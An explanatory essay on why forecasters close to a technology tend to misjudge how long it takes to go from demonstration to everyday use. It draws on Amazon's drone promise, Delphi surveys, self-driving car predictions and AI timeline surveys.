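# Why people close to a technical demonstration misjudge how long deployment will take

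## What has to happen between a demonstration and everyday use

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters who have just seen a new technology work often name a year by which it will be in everyday use, and that year often passes before it is. One explanation is that being close to the result makes the estimate worse, because someone who has watched the hard technical part succeed sees little left to do. Testing this requires knowing what each person forecast, at what scale, and how close they were to the work.

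In December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, unveiled a delivery drone on the American television programme *60 Minutes* and said the service was four or five years away. Five years later Amazon still had no drone delivery service, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Promised Drone Delivery in Five Years… Five Years Ago* (2018). By August 2026 the company was flying from 11 sites in 10 US metropolitan areas and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages that year, according to AVweb's *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities* (2026).

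Even this miss depends on how the forecast was worded. WGBH's *Delivery by drone* (2013) reported that the drones could be airborne "within" four to five years, but Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, gives the estimate as "at least" four or five years, a minimum that proved correct. Two rivals, Wing and Zipline, had passed one million and two million deliveries respectively by August 2026 (Digital Trends, *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal*, 2026), so a forecast about drone delivery by any company would also be judged differently from one about Amazon.

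### Demonstration, availability, deployment, diffusion

A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, under conditions its makers chose or accepted. Commercial availability begins when ordinary customers can buy or use the system, even if few do. Deployment is use of the system for its real purpose by people other than its makers. The term is vague without a scale, such as one hospital or ten cities. Diffusion is the spread of an available technology among its possible users. The lead time is the interval from the demonstration to a stated level of deployment.

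A predicted date can be right for a technology's first demonstration and wrong for its everyday use. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a check of old predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. News reports also obscure the difference. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks, a roboticist and founder of robot companies, described a story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The story was about one taxi that made four round trips a day on a fixed route, with a person in the driver's seat.

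With software, the gap between availability and use is easy to miss, because a company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. (Narayanan and Kapoor call this "deployment is not diffusion"; by deployment they mean release to users, which is closer to commercial availability as defined above.) People who do use a tool may also use it very little. A survey found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, according to a passage by Narayanan and Kapoor quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. For firms, *From the firm- to the application-level*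 (2026) finds that estimates of AI adoption vary widely, and that researchers struggle to distinguish adopting AI from innovating with it.

### The stages

The makers of a demonstration first have to turn it into a repeatable result, one they can produce again at will. They then have to turn that into a reliable product, which strangers can use in conditions nobody selected. A system can pass its makers' tests and still fail at this second step. *Lab vs. Life* cites a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-records company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

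Approval and production follow. *Amazon says it plans to expand drone deliveries to 500 US cities* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that US regulators cleared Amazon for long-range drone deliveries only in 2024. It also lists technical difficulties, staff cuts and local resistance among the causes of delay. Bezos misjudged how long the whole process would take, even though he had expected the regulatory stage. *Amazon Testing Drones Because Otherwise Drones Could Kill Amazon (Delivery)* (Supply Chain 24/7) reported that he attributed his estimate of four or five years largely to the need to work with the aviation authority.

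The first customers use the product in more varied conditions than any test covers. In late 2025 Amazon's drones struck a crane in Arizona and snapped an internet cable in Texas, and both accidents led to federal investigations. Wide use then needs supply chains, maintenance and customer support on a larger scale. Measurable economic effects come last and can take a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that electricity brought no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. *AI and jobs* (2025) found a similar lag for generative AI, whose effects were modest in labour-force data but larger in experiments, and suggested that firms first have to reorganise and invest.

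These steps don't follow a strict order. Amazon ran pilot programmes with real customers before it had the approval it needed to grow, and engineers return to the product when problems arise with early customers. A few technologies skip most of the steps. The atomic bomb is the usual example. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* observes that the bomb's effect was immediate and that nobody could doubt it had worked. The bomb also had only one customer, the government that had paid for it.

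### Two accounts of the timing

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people who jump between four time scales.

Research usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Brooks gives the example of neural networks. The first mathematical model of the neuron appeared in 1943 and a standard version in 1960. Neural networks beat older methods of labelling images in 2012, and large language models followed a decade later. Once the laboratory technology is solid, people often rush to develop it, and major variations appear every six months or so.

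Hype spreads even faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later nearly all the AI advertisements he saw on them were for agents.

Software takes twenty years or more to deploy at scale, even though an extra copy costs nothing to make. Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, and commercial versions shipped 15 years later. Linux, its free descendant, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer to deploy, and Brooks's main example is self-driving cars. A technology must be in continuous use at scale for more than fifty years to reshape an economy.

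Brooks gives no duration for turning a laboratory demonstration, where the research scale stops, into a "really solidly engineered product", where the deployment scale starts. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* he recalls that one of his own research contributions, made 40 years earlier, took 30 years to start becoming practical, which hints at how long this step can take. He also bases his durations on examples he picked, without counting technologies that spread quickly. When a reader suggested that generative AI might cut the wait to 10 years, Brooks gave the fair warning that people had thought the same about every earlier example, but he did not offer a measurement.

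In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate methods (new techniques such as large language models), applications (products built on them) and adoption (the decision by a person or firm to use a product), and argue that the three move at different speeds. They later split adoption into the time individuals need to learn a tool and the time organisations and laws need to change. In slides of the same title, Narayanan uses a different measure for each step: benchmarks for methods, experiments on how much a tool helps its users for applications, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final adaptation. A rising benchmark score is therefore evidence about methods only.

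The stages above fit the two schemes roughly like this:

| Stage | Brooks | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable result | Research, 10–20 years or more | Methods |
| Reliable product | No duration | Applications |
| Approval and production | Deployment at scale, 20 years or more | Adoption, which safety demands slow down |
| First customers | Deployment at scale | Adoption |
| Wide use | Deployment at scale | Adoption and diffusion |
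| Economic effect | Reshaping the economy, over 50 years | Organisational and legal change, over decades |

Brooks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes wrong dates to mistaking the pace of one stage for the pace of the whole process. All three deny that cheap copying removes the human part of the delay, and they expect economic transformation to take decades. Brooks gives durations, while Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for delay and describe a feedback loop in which developers improve a product by learning from its existing users.

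Some company heads accept the basic separation between what a technology can do and how widely it is used. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI's economic impact could be much greater than it was then even if capabilities stopped improving, according to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). The disagreement is over how long deployment takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the case that it could be fast, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and more capable systems might adapt themselves to an organisation and remove obstacles to their own use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those first users were curious early adopters, that growth then slowed to perhaps another 100 million over the following year, and that nobody reorganises their work in two months.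 Their reply refutes the argument from ChatGPT's early growth, but it leaves open whether future systems could do some of the adapting themselves, which the record of past technologies cannot settle alone.

### How to score a date

The simplest score is the signed error, the actual year minus the forecast year, which is positive when the event happens later than forecast. For a forecast that gives a range, Mullins counts from the midpoint. The midpoint of Bezos's forecast was mid-2018, and Amazon's network grew to about ten metropolitan areas in the year to August 2026, so the signed error for reaching that scale is seven to eight years.

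Years alone can mislead, since two years' delay is serious for a two-year forecast and trivial for a twenty-year one. The ratio of actual to predicted lead time corrects for this:

ratio = (actual date − date of forecast) ÷ (forecast date − date of forecast)

Bezos predicted about 4.5 years and the wait was about 12, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was roughly 2.7. Mullins's rule for success also measures error relative to the forecast interval, and allows 30% on either side. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event falls between 1997 and 2003, which is a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Ratios should be averaged with a geometric mean. If one project takes twice as long as predicted and another half as long, the ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that projects tend to run late, while the geometric mean is 1.

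Bias is a forecaster's average error when early and late misses can cancel out, while inaccuracy is the average size of the misses regardless of direction. A forecaster who is ten years too early once and ten years too late once has no bias but misses by ten years on average. Mullins analysed 423 forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found plenty of inaccuracy but no general bias towards early or late dates. An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), also found errors in both directions about equally often. It found that experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when.

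These averages leave out events that have not happened, because an event has no error in years until it happens. Mullins's set contains 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from one 1964 report by the research organisation RAND. Only 19 of the events had a date to score, and their mean signed error was −6.26 years, as if the experts had been too cautious. If the other 39 had come just over three years late on average, the mean for the whole set would be about zero. No forecast in the set looked more than 36 years ahead, so any event from the 1964 report that had not happened when Mullins wrote in 2018 was at least 18 years overdue. The mean of −6.26 years is therefore weak evidence about whether the experts were too optimistic overall.

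Checking recent forecasts raises a related problem, because some of the predicted events have not happened yet. Suppose someone in 2026 checks a batch of predictions made in 2020. If they count only events that have already happened, a ten-year forecast is included only if it came true early, so the forecasters look too cautious. If they count only forecasts whose date has passed, they leave out the long ones, and the same forecasters look too hopeful. It is sounder to keep the whole batch and record each event that has not happened as "at least this late so far".

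### Who counts as close

People can be close to a technology in three ways. A researcher who builds the system knows its failures in detail, but may never have taken a product through approval or supported a customer. The head of the company also sees budgets, suppliers and regulators, and investors and staff listen to any date he or she gives. Unlike these two insiders, a specialist forecaster follows the field for a living without building anything in it, and so has less private knowledge and less reason to promote the technology. None of the three necessarily knows much about the work that the technology is supposed to change, and Narayanan argues that people in a profession know far more than AI experts about what AI can do in their own work.

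Insiders and forecasters may also reason differently from the same facts. An inside view bases the estimate on the plan and features of the case at hand, while an outside view bases it on how long comparable cases, known as the reference class, took. For Amazon in 2013, the inside view was based on the prototype, the warehouses and the expected talks with the aviation authority. An outside view would have been based on how long other new kinds of aircraft took to get from prototype to routine commercial service. People who rely on the inside view alone are prone to the planning fallacy, which is expecting a task to finish sooner than it does despite knowing that similar tasks ran late.

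## Whether people closer to a technology give shorter estimates

If closeness to a technology distorts people's sense of timing, those closer to it should give earlier dates. Several researchers have compared forecasters at different distances from the same technology, and most found roughly this pattern, though the gaps are often small and the groups rarely answered exactly the same question. Far fewer have checked whether the earliest estimates were also the least accurate.

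### Experts who rated their own knowledge

The most direct comparisons come from Delphi surveys, in which the organisers ask many experts the same questions anonymously, show them the group's answers, and then ask again. Japan's government has run such a survey about every five years since 1971, and Germany, Austria and Britain ran their own in the 1990s. Participants can rate their knowledge of each item separately, so researchers can see whether specialists on an item answer differently from the others. The same person may be a specialist on one item and close to a layperson on the next.

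In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) compared people's self-rated knowledge with their optimism in the German survey of 1993 and the Austrian survey of 1998. The more people claimed to know about an innovation, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people working in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. Their optimism was strongest about whether the innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and the chance of leading its commercial use.

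Tichy attributes the bias to the experts' involvement in the work and to their underestimating the problems of realisation and diffusion, which correspond roughly to the later stages between a demonstration and everyday use. Ignorance of those stages can't be the whole explanation, because business experts were the least cautious, even though companies deal with customers, suppliers and regulators and university laboratories mostly don't. Having a stake in the result seems to have outweighed whatever business experts had learned about getting a product to market. Some of the optimism may also come from who becomes a specialist, since, as *The Quality of Expertise* points out, people who decide to research a question presumably believe that the research will be fruitful.

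Tichy found that experts' over-optimism was stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. If experts were simply getting carried away by breakthroughs, it should be strongest for the most pioneering innovations. The result fits the explanation from neglected diffusion quite well, because these innovations leave little to demonstrate and most of the remaining work is getting people to change what they do. Experts may also defend a field harder when its prospects are poor. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) cites more than 100 interviews in which Shrum found that specialists overvalue their own work, and do so more in less innovative areas.

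The strength of Tichy's finding depends on what questions the participants answered. The German organisers translated a Japanese questionnaire from 1991 with more than 1,100 topics in 16 fields, and 857 Germans completed both rounds. For each topic, participants rated their knowledge as high, medium, low or none, and the organisers dropped the answers of anyone who chose "none". Participants then picked the five-year block between 1991 and 2020 in which they expected the topic to come true, or chose "not by 2020".

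Nearly every topic also specified a stage. "Development" meant, for instance, a first prototype. "Practical use" meant the first object that someone could use at an acceptable cost, and "widespread use" meant that it had become common. Participants therefore had much less room to confuse a demonstration with everyday use than people whom a journalist asks when a technology will "arrive".

Two features of the method probably make the gap between specialists and others look smaller than it is. Between rounds everyone sees the group's answers, and people who are unsure of their own tend to move towards the majority. To calculate dates, Kuwahara and colleagues also treated "not by 2020" as 2021–2025, so someone who thought a technology would never work counts as expecting it only a few years later than everyone else.

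The Austrian survey is harder to interpret. According to *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi* (Aichholzer, 2002), 1,127 people completed the second round, judging 271 possible innovations in seven fields, including transport, lifelong learning and medical technology. Participants rated their own knowledge on a five-point scale modelled on Austrian school marks, and the organisers counted only answers from people with at least medium knowledge. The results therefore compare well-informed people with very well-informed people and exclude the general public. The organisers asked how likely each innovation was to be realised in Austria within 15 years, but not in which year. Optimism in the Austrian half of Tichy's material therefore means greater confidence that an innovation will be realised within that period, which can't be converted into a shorter lead time.

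The Austrian organisers, too, designed their survey to influence decisions as well as to forecast. They recruited many decision-makers and encouraged experts to take part by stressing that the results would reach the minister. A business expert who rated a technology as very likely may have been forecasting, lobbying or both. Kuwahara and colleagues raise the same worry about Delphi surveys in general, suggesting that an unknown share of the answers may be strategic signals.

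Most answers in these surveys don't come from insiders at all. Kuwahara and colleagues combine the self-ratings into an index of expert knowledge:

index = 100 × (4 × high + 2 × medium + 1 × low + 0 × none) ÷ (4 × all respondents)

Each word stands for the number of people who chose that answer. The index is 100 if everyone claims high knowledge and 25 if everyone claims low knowledge, and the average over all topics was about 25. The overall result of such a survey is therefore mostly the opinion of people at some distance from the technology. Tichy recommends mixing top specialists with informed people from outside the specialism, as do Kuwahara and colleagues, because the specialists tend to be too hopeful.

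The German and Japanese answers also allow a rough comparison between countries. German participants rated their knowledge of space technology considerably higher than Japanese participants did, and expected advances in it sooner. The Japanese gave earlier dates for information technology and electronics, and the Germans for materials. Kuwahara and colleagues think this reflects the state of research in each country. That would be a good reason for an earlier date, since a country that is ahead may well make the advance first. The differences were small. The average date over all topics was 2006 in both countries, and for 62% of topics the two countries' dates were less than three years apart.

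### Dates for self-driving cars

Predictions about self-driving cars let us compare the companies that build a technology with the people who write about it. Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues (2023), in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, gathered American and worldwide predictions from both groups. They searched four databases of research articles and reports, read 633 texts in full, and found that most of the predictions were repeated from other sources. They traced these to their origins, which left 67 original predictions from 43 sources. For the companies, they searched news articles and press releases from 2010 to September 2022.

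The median prediction in the published sources was that automated vehicles would become commercially available 6 years after the prediction was made, taking the earliest year where a source gave a range. Among companies, the median was 4.5 years for cars sold to private owners and 3.5 years for ride-hailing, taxis and deliveries. The company median for the technology itself to be ready was 1.5 years, but it is based on six predictions, four of them from Tesla.

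This is the expected order, with the builders more hopeful by a year and a half or more. The two sides were not predicting quite the same thing, however. Engineers grade automated driving by levels. At Level 3 the car drives itself some of the time but a person must be ready to take over, at Level 4 it needs no person within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no person anywhere. When Agrawal and colleagues break down the published predictions by level, Level 5 stands out:

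| Predictions of commercial availability | Number | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, Level 3 | 3 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Published, Level 4 | 7 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Published, Level 4 or 5 | 9 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Published, Level 5 | 8 | 13 | 14.9 |
| Companies, private vehicles | 20 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Companies, ride-hailing, taxis and deliveries | 10 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Without the eight Level 5 predictions, the published predictions have a mean of 5.0 years (19 predictions), between the two company figures. None of the 30 company predictions in the table specifies Level 5 alone. Much of the apparent gap between builders and writers may therefore exist because writers more often considered a harder goal. The samples are too small to settle this, but they don't support a strong claim that companies were far more optimistic about the same product.

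The sampling is uneven as well. Agrawal and colleagues found too many company predictions to review systematically, so they looked for dates from all the major companies. They warn that the result may be biased. The dates came from news coverage and press releases, where a bold date is more likely to appear than a vague one. Some companies are also counted more than once, including BMW, which made three of the 20 predictions for private vehicles.

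Insiders' estimates also differed from one another by much more than the two medians do. In 2015 Uber expected to have a driverless fleet by 2030, 15 years later. In 2022 the robotaxi company Zoox thought the necessary technology was still 20 to 30 years away. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, Google's self-driving company, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in any condition without human help would never exist. Some published forecasts were far more optimistic. One from 2015 predicted that most vehicles would be at Level 5 by 2030, and one from 2017 predicted that such vehicles would account for 95% of use by 2031.

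The published predictions suggest that outsiders also neglect the later stages. The median predicted wait was 5.5 years for the technology to be ready (8 predictions) and 6 years for it to be commercially available (27 predictions). Different people made many of these predictions, so the half-year between the medians isn't any one person's estimate. It is still very little time for approval, production and a first market.

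By contrast, older predictions about automated highways, published between 1967 and 1997, had a median of 7.5 years for the technology (based on four predictions) and 29.5 years for availability (based on only two). An automated highway needs new equipment in the road itself, which may have made the work of deployment hard to overlook.

By September 2022, according to Agrawal and colleagues, no group's dates for mass deployment had come true. Of the 25 company predictions for 2022 or earlier, they mark 23 as missed and leave two unmarked. The 23 missed predictions looked a median of two years ahead, compared with nine years for the 11 company predictions for later dates, so the forecasts that could be checked were mainly the shortest ones. Most published forecasts of market share can't be checked yet, since they predict that automated vehicles will make up about 10–25% of all vehicles by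 2030 and more than half by 2050.

Even so, a rough calculation shows that closeness to the technology could explain only a little of the error here. A company giving the companies' median estimate for private vehicles in 2016 would have predicted 2020 or 2021, and a published source giving the literature's median estimate that year would have predicted 2022. Mass deployment had not arrived by 2022, so relying on the literature instead of the companies would have made a forecast about a year and a half more realistic, but still wrong.

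### AI researchers and other people

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises an earlier analysis of predictions about when AI would match human thinking. The dates were scattered widely, with no sign of converging, and experts' dates did not visibly differ from those of non-experts.

This finding is about capability. A machine could match human thinking in one laboratory without anyone else using it, so a forecaster can rightly ignore production, regulation and customers. The finding therefore doesn't count against Tichy's explanation that people close to a technology neglect diffusion. It fits poorly with the other half of Tichy's account, because involvement in the work should make people hopeful about capability too.

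The result also depends on how people are grouped. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses a dataset of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The median date predicted by people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI researchers were in turn more optimistic than people outside the field, though the samples for this second comparison were small and hard to classify. Counting AGI specialists and other AI researchers together as "experts" can hide the gap between them.

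Futurists, who write about the future for a living and mostly don't build AI, were the most optimistic group in those data by a small margin. If that result is reliable, early dates are linked to enthusiasm for the subject at least as much as to closeness to it, and people who choose to work on AGI tend to have both. AI Impacts adds that the specialists might give earlier dates because they know more, which is hard to rule out.

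Researchers' private expectations are not always as short as the famous predictions. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, cites a 1973 poll in which Michie asked 63 experts working in or around AI when machines would reach the level of an adult human. One said within 10 years, 16 said 20 years, 20 said 50 years and 26 said more than 50. The 17 with the shortest answers were wrong, but nearly three quarters of the group expected to wait half a century or longer. The post suggests that experts who publish predictions unprompted may differ from those who only answer a survey, and offers the poll as a single data point.

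### Whether the earlier dates were worse

The more optimistic of two forecasts can still be the more accurate one. Suppose a technology takes 12 years to reach ten cities. A specialist who predicted 9 years was more optimistic than an outsider who predicted 20, but also much closer. Calling the specialist biased because the outsider gave a later date assumes that the outsider was right.

Tichy's comparison is open to this objection. The Austrian participants answered in 1997 about the following 15 years. When Tichy wrote in 2002, about ten of those years were still to come, as was most of the German survey's period, so he had to measure optimism largely against other participants' answers. The comparison establishes a difference between groups, and Tichy's explanation for it is plausible, but it was too early to tell which group was closer to the truth.

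Checks of other forecasts against events don't show whether people closer to a technology give shorter estimates. Aichholzer cites earlier studies in which Delphi forecasts of technology had a passable hit rate, and the large collections by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues had errors in both directions. These results cover whole panels or mixed sets of forecasts, and a panel's average error is weak evidence about the members closest to the technology if they are a minority.

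An expert panel can even forecast something that has already happened. In the Japanese survey of 1991, participants answered one question about information technology and electronics in both rounds before a company told the organisers that it had developed the technology some years earlier. The organisers removed the question from their report. The company's staff, who were closest to the technology, knew it already existed while a large group of well-qualified experts was still estimating when it would be developed. Someone who discounts every insider's date will sometimes discard information like this.

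Few studies have directly tested whether the most knowledgeable people forecast better, and the available results conflict. Kuwahara and colleagues mention an experiment, reported by Rowe and colleagues in 1991, in which organisers added a particularly knowledgeable expert to an existing Delphi group. The group's estimates became less valid after the expert exchanged views with the others. This is only one experiment, and the expert may have done harm as much by influencing the others as by forecasting poorly.

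In a different field, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate, both about average outcomes and about the effects of the policy. However, predicting the result of a defined experiment is a much narrower task than predicting when a technology will spread, and it depends on knowledge that economists have. Knowing a subject is also different from being invested in a particular product, and the self-ratings in a Delphi survey can't distinguish the two.

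Armstrong and colleagues describe two cases that point the other way. Some of the founders of AI research predicted rapid progress in their proposal for a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field, later criticised its expectations. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the founders' predictions should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure available at the time, yet they turned out wildly inaccurate, while Dreyfus's criticism held up well. Both cases were chosen because they were famous, so they can't establish how often outsiders beat insiders. They do show that good credentials and direct knowledge of the work are not enough to identify the better forecast in advance.

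The German and Japanese surveys now allow a much better test. For each topic, their reports list the answers of people who rated their knowledge "high" separately from those of all participants, and the period they cover ended in 2020. Researchers could compare both sets of answers with what happened on each topic, separately for prototypes and widespread use. If Tichy's explanation is right, the specialists' extra error should be small for prototypes and grow towards widespread use, where neglected problems of realisation and diffusion have the most time to cause delay.

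## Who becomes an expert and whose dates are made public

The expert dates that reach the public can be too early even if no expert reasons badly. People who expect a technology soon are more likely to make a career of it, and those with the boldest dates may be more likely to announce them. These two selection effects could explain part of the gap between specialists' forecasts and other people's without closeness itself causing any error.

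### Who joins the field

AI Impacts argues that a person's view of when a technology will arrive depends partly on what they know about it and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism or how they read the history of technology. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, so many of its researchers were hopeful before they learned much about it. Someone picked at random and given the same training would, on average, predict a later date. The same selection should happen again within AI, when the researchers most hopeful about human-level machines choose to specialise in AGI.

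To see how large the effect could be, suppose that people's dates for some technology follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 2060 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The most optimistic quarter enter the field. The cut-off then falls in 2053, and the entrants' average is earlier than the whole population's by

shift = standard deviation × height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off ÷ share who enter = 10 × 0.318 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 12.7 years

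This puts the entrants' average at about 2047. Those who stay out average about 2064, so a survey of both groups would show a 17-year gap, about four years of which come from the outsiders estimating too late. The effect on insiders is stronger in a smaller field. If only the most optimistic 1% entered, their average would be nearly 27 years too early, while the outsiders' average would be almost the same as the average for both groups combined.

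Real filters are weaker than this one, which admits everyone who expects the technology before a certain date and nobody else. People also choose a field for its pay, or because they are good at mathematics. If the correlation between expecting an early date and being inclined to join were 0.3 instead of 1, the shift would fall from 12.7 years to 3.8. The bell curve fits badly when people expect a technology soon. With an average wait of ten years, the entrants would on average believe that the technology had arrived almost three years ago. The calculation also assumes that people's views don't change after they join, although years of work on a problem could make them more cautious or more hopeful.

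A more serious problem is that the example assumes the whole population's average is correct. If the entrants understood the technology better, their early dates reflect that knowledge, not bias. AGI specialists' dates are two decades earlier than other AI researchers', and there are several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts treats these gaps as the most that selection is likely to explain, since wishful thinking or the planning fallacy could account for some of the difference. But the gaps are an upper limit only if nothing about working on AI makes people's dates later. If the work makes people more cautious, selection must be stronger than the gaps suggest, because it has to outweigh that caution.

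A field full of optimists distorts the public's picture only if its members make a disproportionate share of the predictions. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and that such researchers made 29 of the 41 individual statements since 2000 in its main dataset. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving found similar problems with most surveys on human-level AI, some of which mainly questioned researchers and enthusiasts devoted to that goal.

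All of these figures are about capability, specifically when machines will match people. The filter may be stricter for products. Someone who expects the first customers in 30 years can reasonably join a university laboratory, but has little reason to found a company whose investors want their money back in ten. That would fit Tichy's finding that experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities.

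### Michie's poll and the famous dates

Early AI researchers are known for absurd optimism, largely because of a few public predictions, such as Herbert Simon's that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. But *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists in which only 17 of the 63 who answered expected adult-level AI within 20 years. The median answer was 50 years.

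Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this median wait is longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was typically 30 to 40 years. The dataset AI Impacts used contains only 11 other predictions from before 1980, so if the poll and the public predictions disagree, the public predictions are the outliers. Grace adds that public statements tend to be more optimistic.

A modest preference for early dates would be enough to hide a cautious majority. If each of the 17 scientists with the shortest estimates had been ten times as likely to appear in the press as each of the other 46, nearly four fifths of the published estimates would have been 20 years or less, although only 27% of the scientists gave estimates that short.

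The poll can't establish that this happened. Simon made his prediction about 15 years before the poll, and researchers may simply have become more cautious after seeing how slowly the work went. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares the poll with the rest of the dataset, after sorting the other predictions into Michie's categories, and still finds the poll clearly more pessimistic. But that comparison mixes predictions from different decades. The poll also had no category between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected to wait 35 may have chosen 50. Little is known about how the participants were chosen, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll.

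The poll also provides little evidence about everyday use. The most relevant question was how many years it would take before "significant industrial spin-off", which could mean useful by-products of AI research long before any machine matched an adult. Michie reports no question about how long a human-level system would take to spread once it existed. In the same article, he thought that complete working models of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, were not very far off, but he treated how long they would take to approach human ability as a separate topic. He also warned that there was no objective basis for predicting either the rate of development or its social impact.

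Some of his colleagues did ask about the later stages. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) describes a Delphi survey in which AI experts gave separate dates for the prototype and commercial version of each hypothetical product. So people in the field already knew in 1973 that a working prototype and a product could be years apart.

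### What an early date can bring in

An early date can attract money, staff and allies that a late one can't. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied how people talk about the future of xenotransplantation, which means transplanting animal organs and tissues into humans. They interviewed researchers, policymakers and clinicians, held focus groups with members of the public, and read older documents. One interviewee who knew the research well thought that all new medical technologies attract unwise optimism at first, because their promoters need investment.

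Brown and Michael point out that expectations can raise a company's share value long before it has a product, and the company can use that value to pay for research or reward its staff. If the promise fails, the loss usually falls on investors, patients and public policy makers, while entrepreneurs move on to newer fields. This weakens the penalty for a missed date and may also renew the selection for optimism, since the most hopeful people keep gathering around the newest technologies.

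Promises help bring about work that would not otherwise have happened. *A Sociology of Expectations* cites van Lente's description of a technological promise as a kind of unspoken contract that draws attention, guides people's efforts and justifies what they do. *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app*, which reviews the same line of research, likewise describes promises as helping to build alliances and secure funding. A researcher choosing between two young fields has good reason to join the one that seems closer to success. A promise to deliver in five years can therefore be wrong and still speed up the work, if it attracts enough people and money to finish in eight years instead of fifteen.

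New fields depend most on such promises. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002 to study them, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results. *Failed technology futures*, a historical survey of predictions about information technology and transport, argues that technological development inherently moves from sweeping promises to sober assessments. Brown and Michael argue that the more uncertain a new field is, the more its members need talk of revolution to hold it together. An unusually early date may therefore reflect a field's need for support rather than how close its technology is to everyday use. This research mostly describes the effects of promises and doesn't measure how many years the need for support takes off a typical estimate.

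Incentives can also favour late dates. In June 1972 ten men from AI research and related industries, including Michie, met at Lake Como to discuss the dangers that intelligent machines might pose. In *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, Powell (2023) says they predicted risks but put off any action until the machines were more capable, claiming it was "too early" to speculate about the effects on society. Powell considers this claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. Researchers can gain by telling investors that a product is close while assuring critics that its consequences are far away.

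### Wanting a technology to succeed

Members of a Delphi panel answer anonymously, so they don't have to defend a date in public, but they may still want the technology to succeed. Desirability bias is the tendency to think an outcome is more likely, or nearer, because one wants it. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, list it among the biases that affect panellists' first estimates, before they have seen anyone else's answers. Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, discuss it alongside overconfidence and the planning fallacy.

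Later survey rounds may not correct this bias. If most of a panel works on the technology and wants it to succeed, the group average shown to each member will have the same bias. Winkler and Moser describe panellists who drift towards the majority or cling to their first answer, and argue that organisers can reduce all of these biases by designing the survey carefully.

Researchers can look for desirability bias by asking people what they want as well as what they expect. Firschein and colleagues did this by asking AI experts how desirable each product's applications were. If the experts who most want a product also expect it soonest, the bias is a possible reason, though people may also come to want what they already consider feasible.

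### Forecasts, targets and sales claims

Speakers influenced by desirability bias still believe the dates they give, but other dates were never forecasts. When Bezos said on television that drone delivery was four or five years away, he may have been stating what he expected, setting a goal for Amazon's engineers or advertising the company. We can't tell which from the interview alone.

The difference affects how we should score a missed date. Managers may set an early target on purpose, to keep a project moving. If they choose dates they expect to meet one time in three, they will miss two thirds of them even if their judgement is perfect. Someone who later collects the missed dates will conclude that the managers were bad forecasters. A sales claim is an even poorer guide to what the speaker expects, because it is meant to get someone to buy, invest or join.

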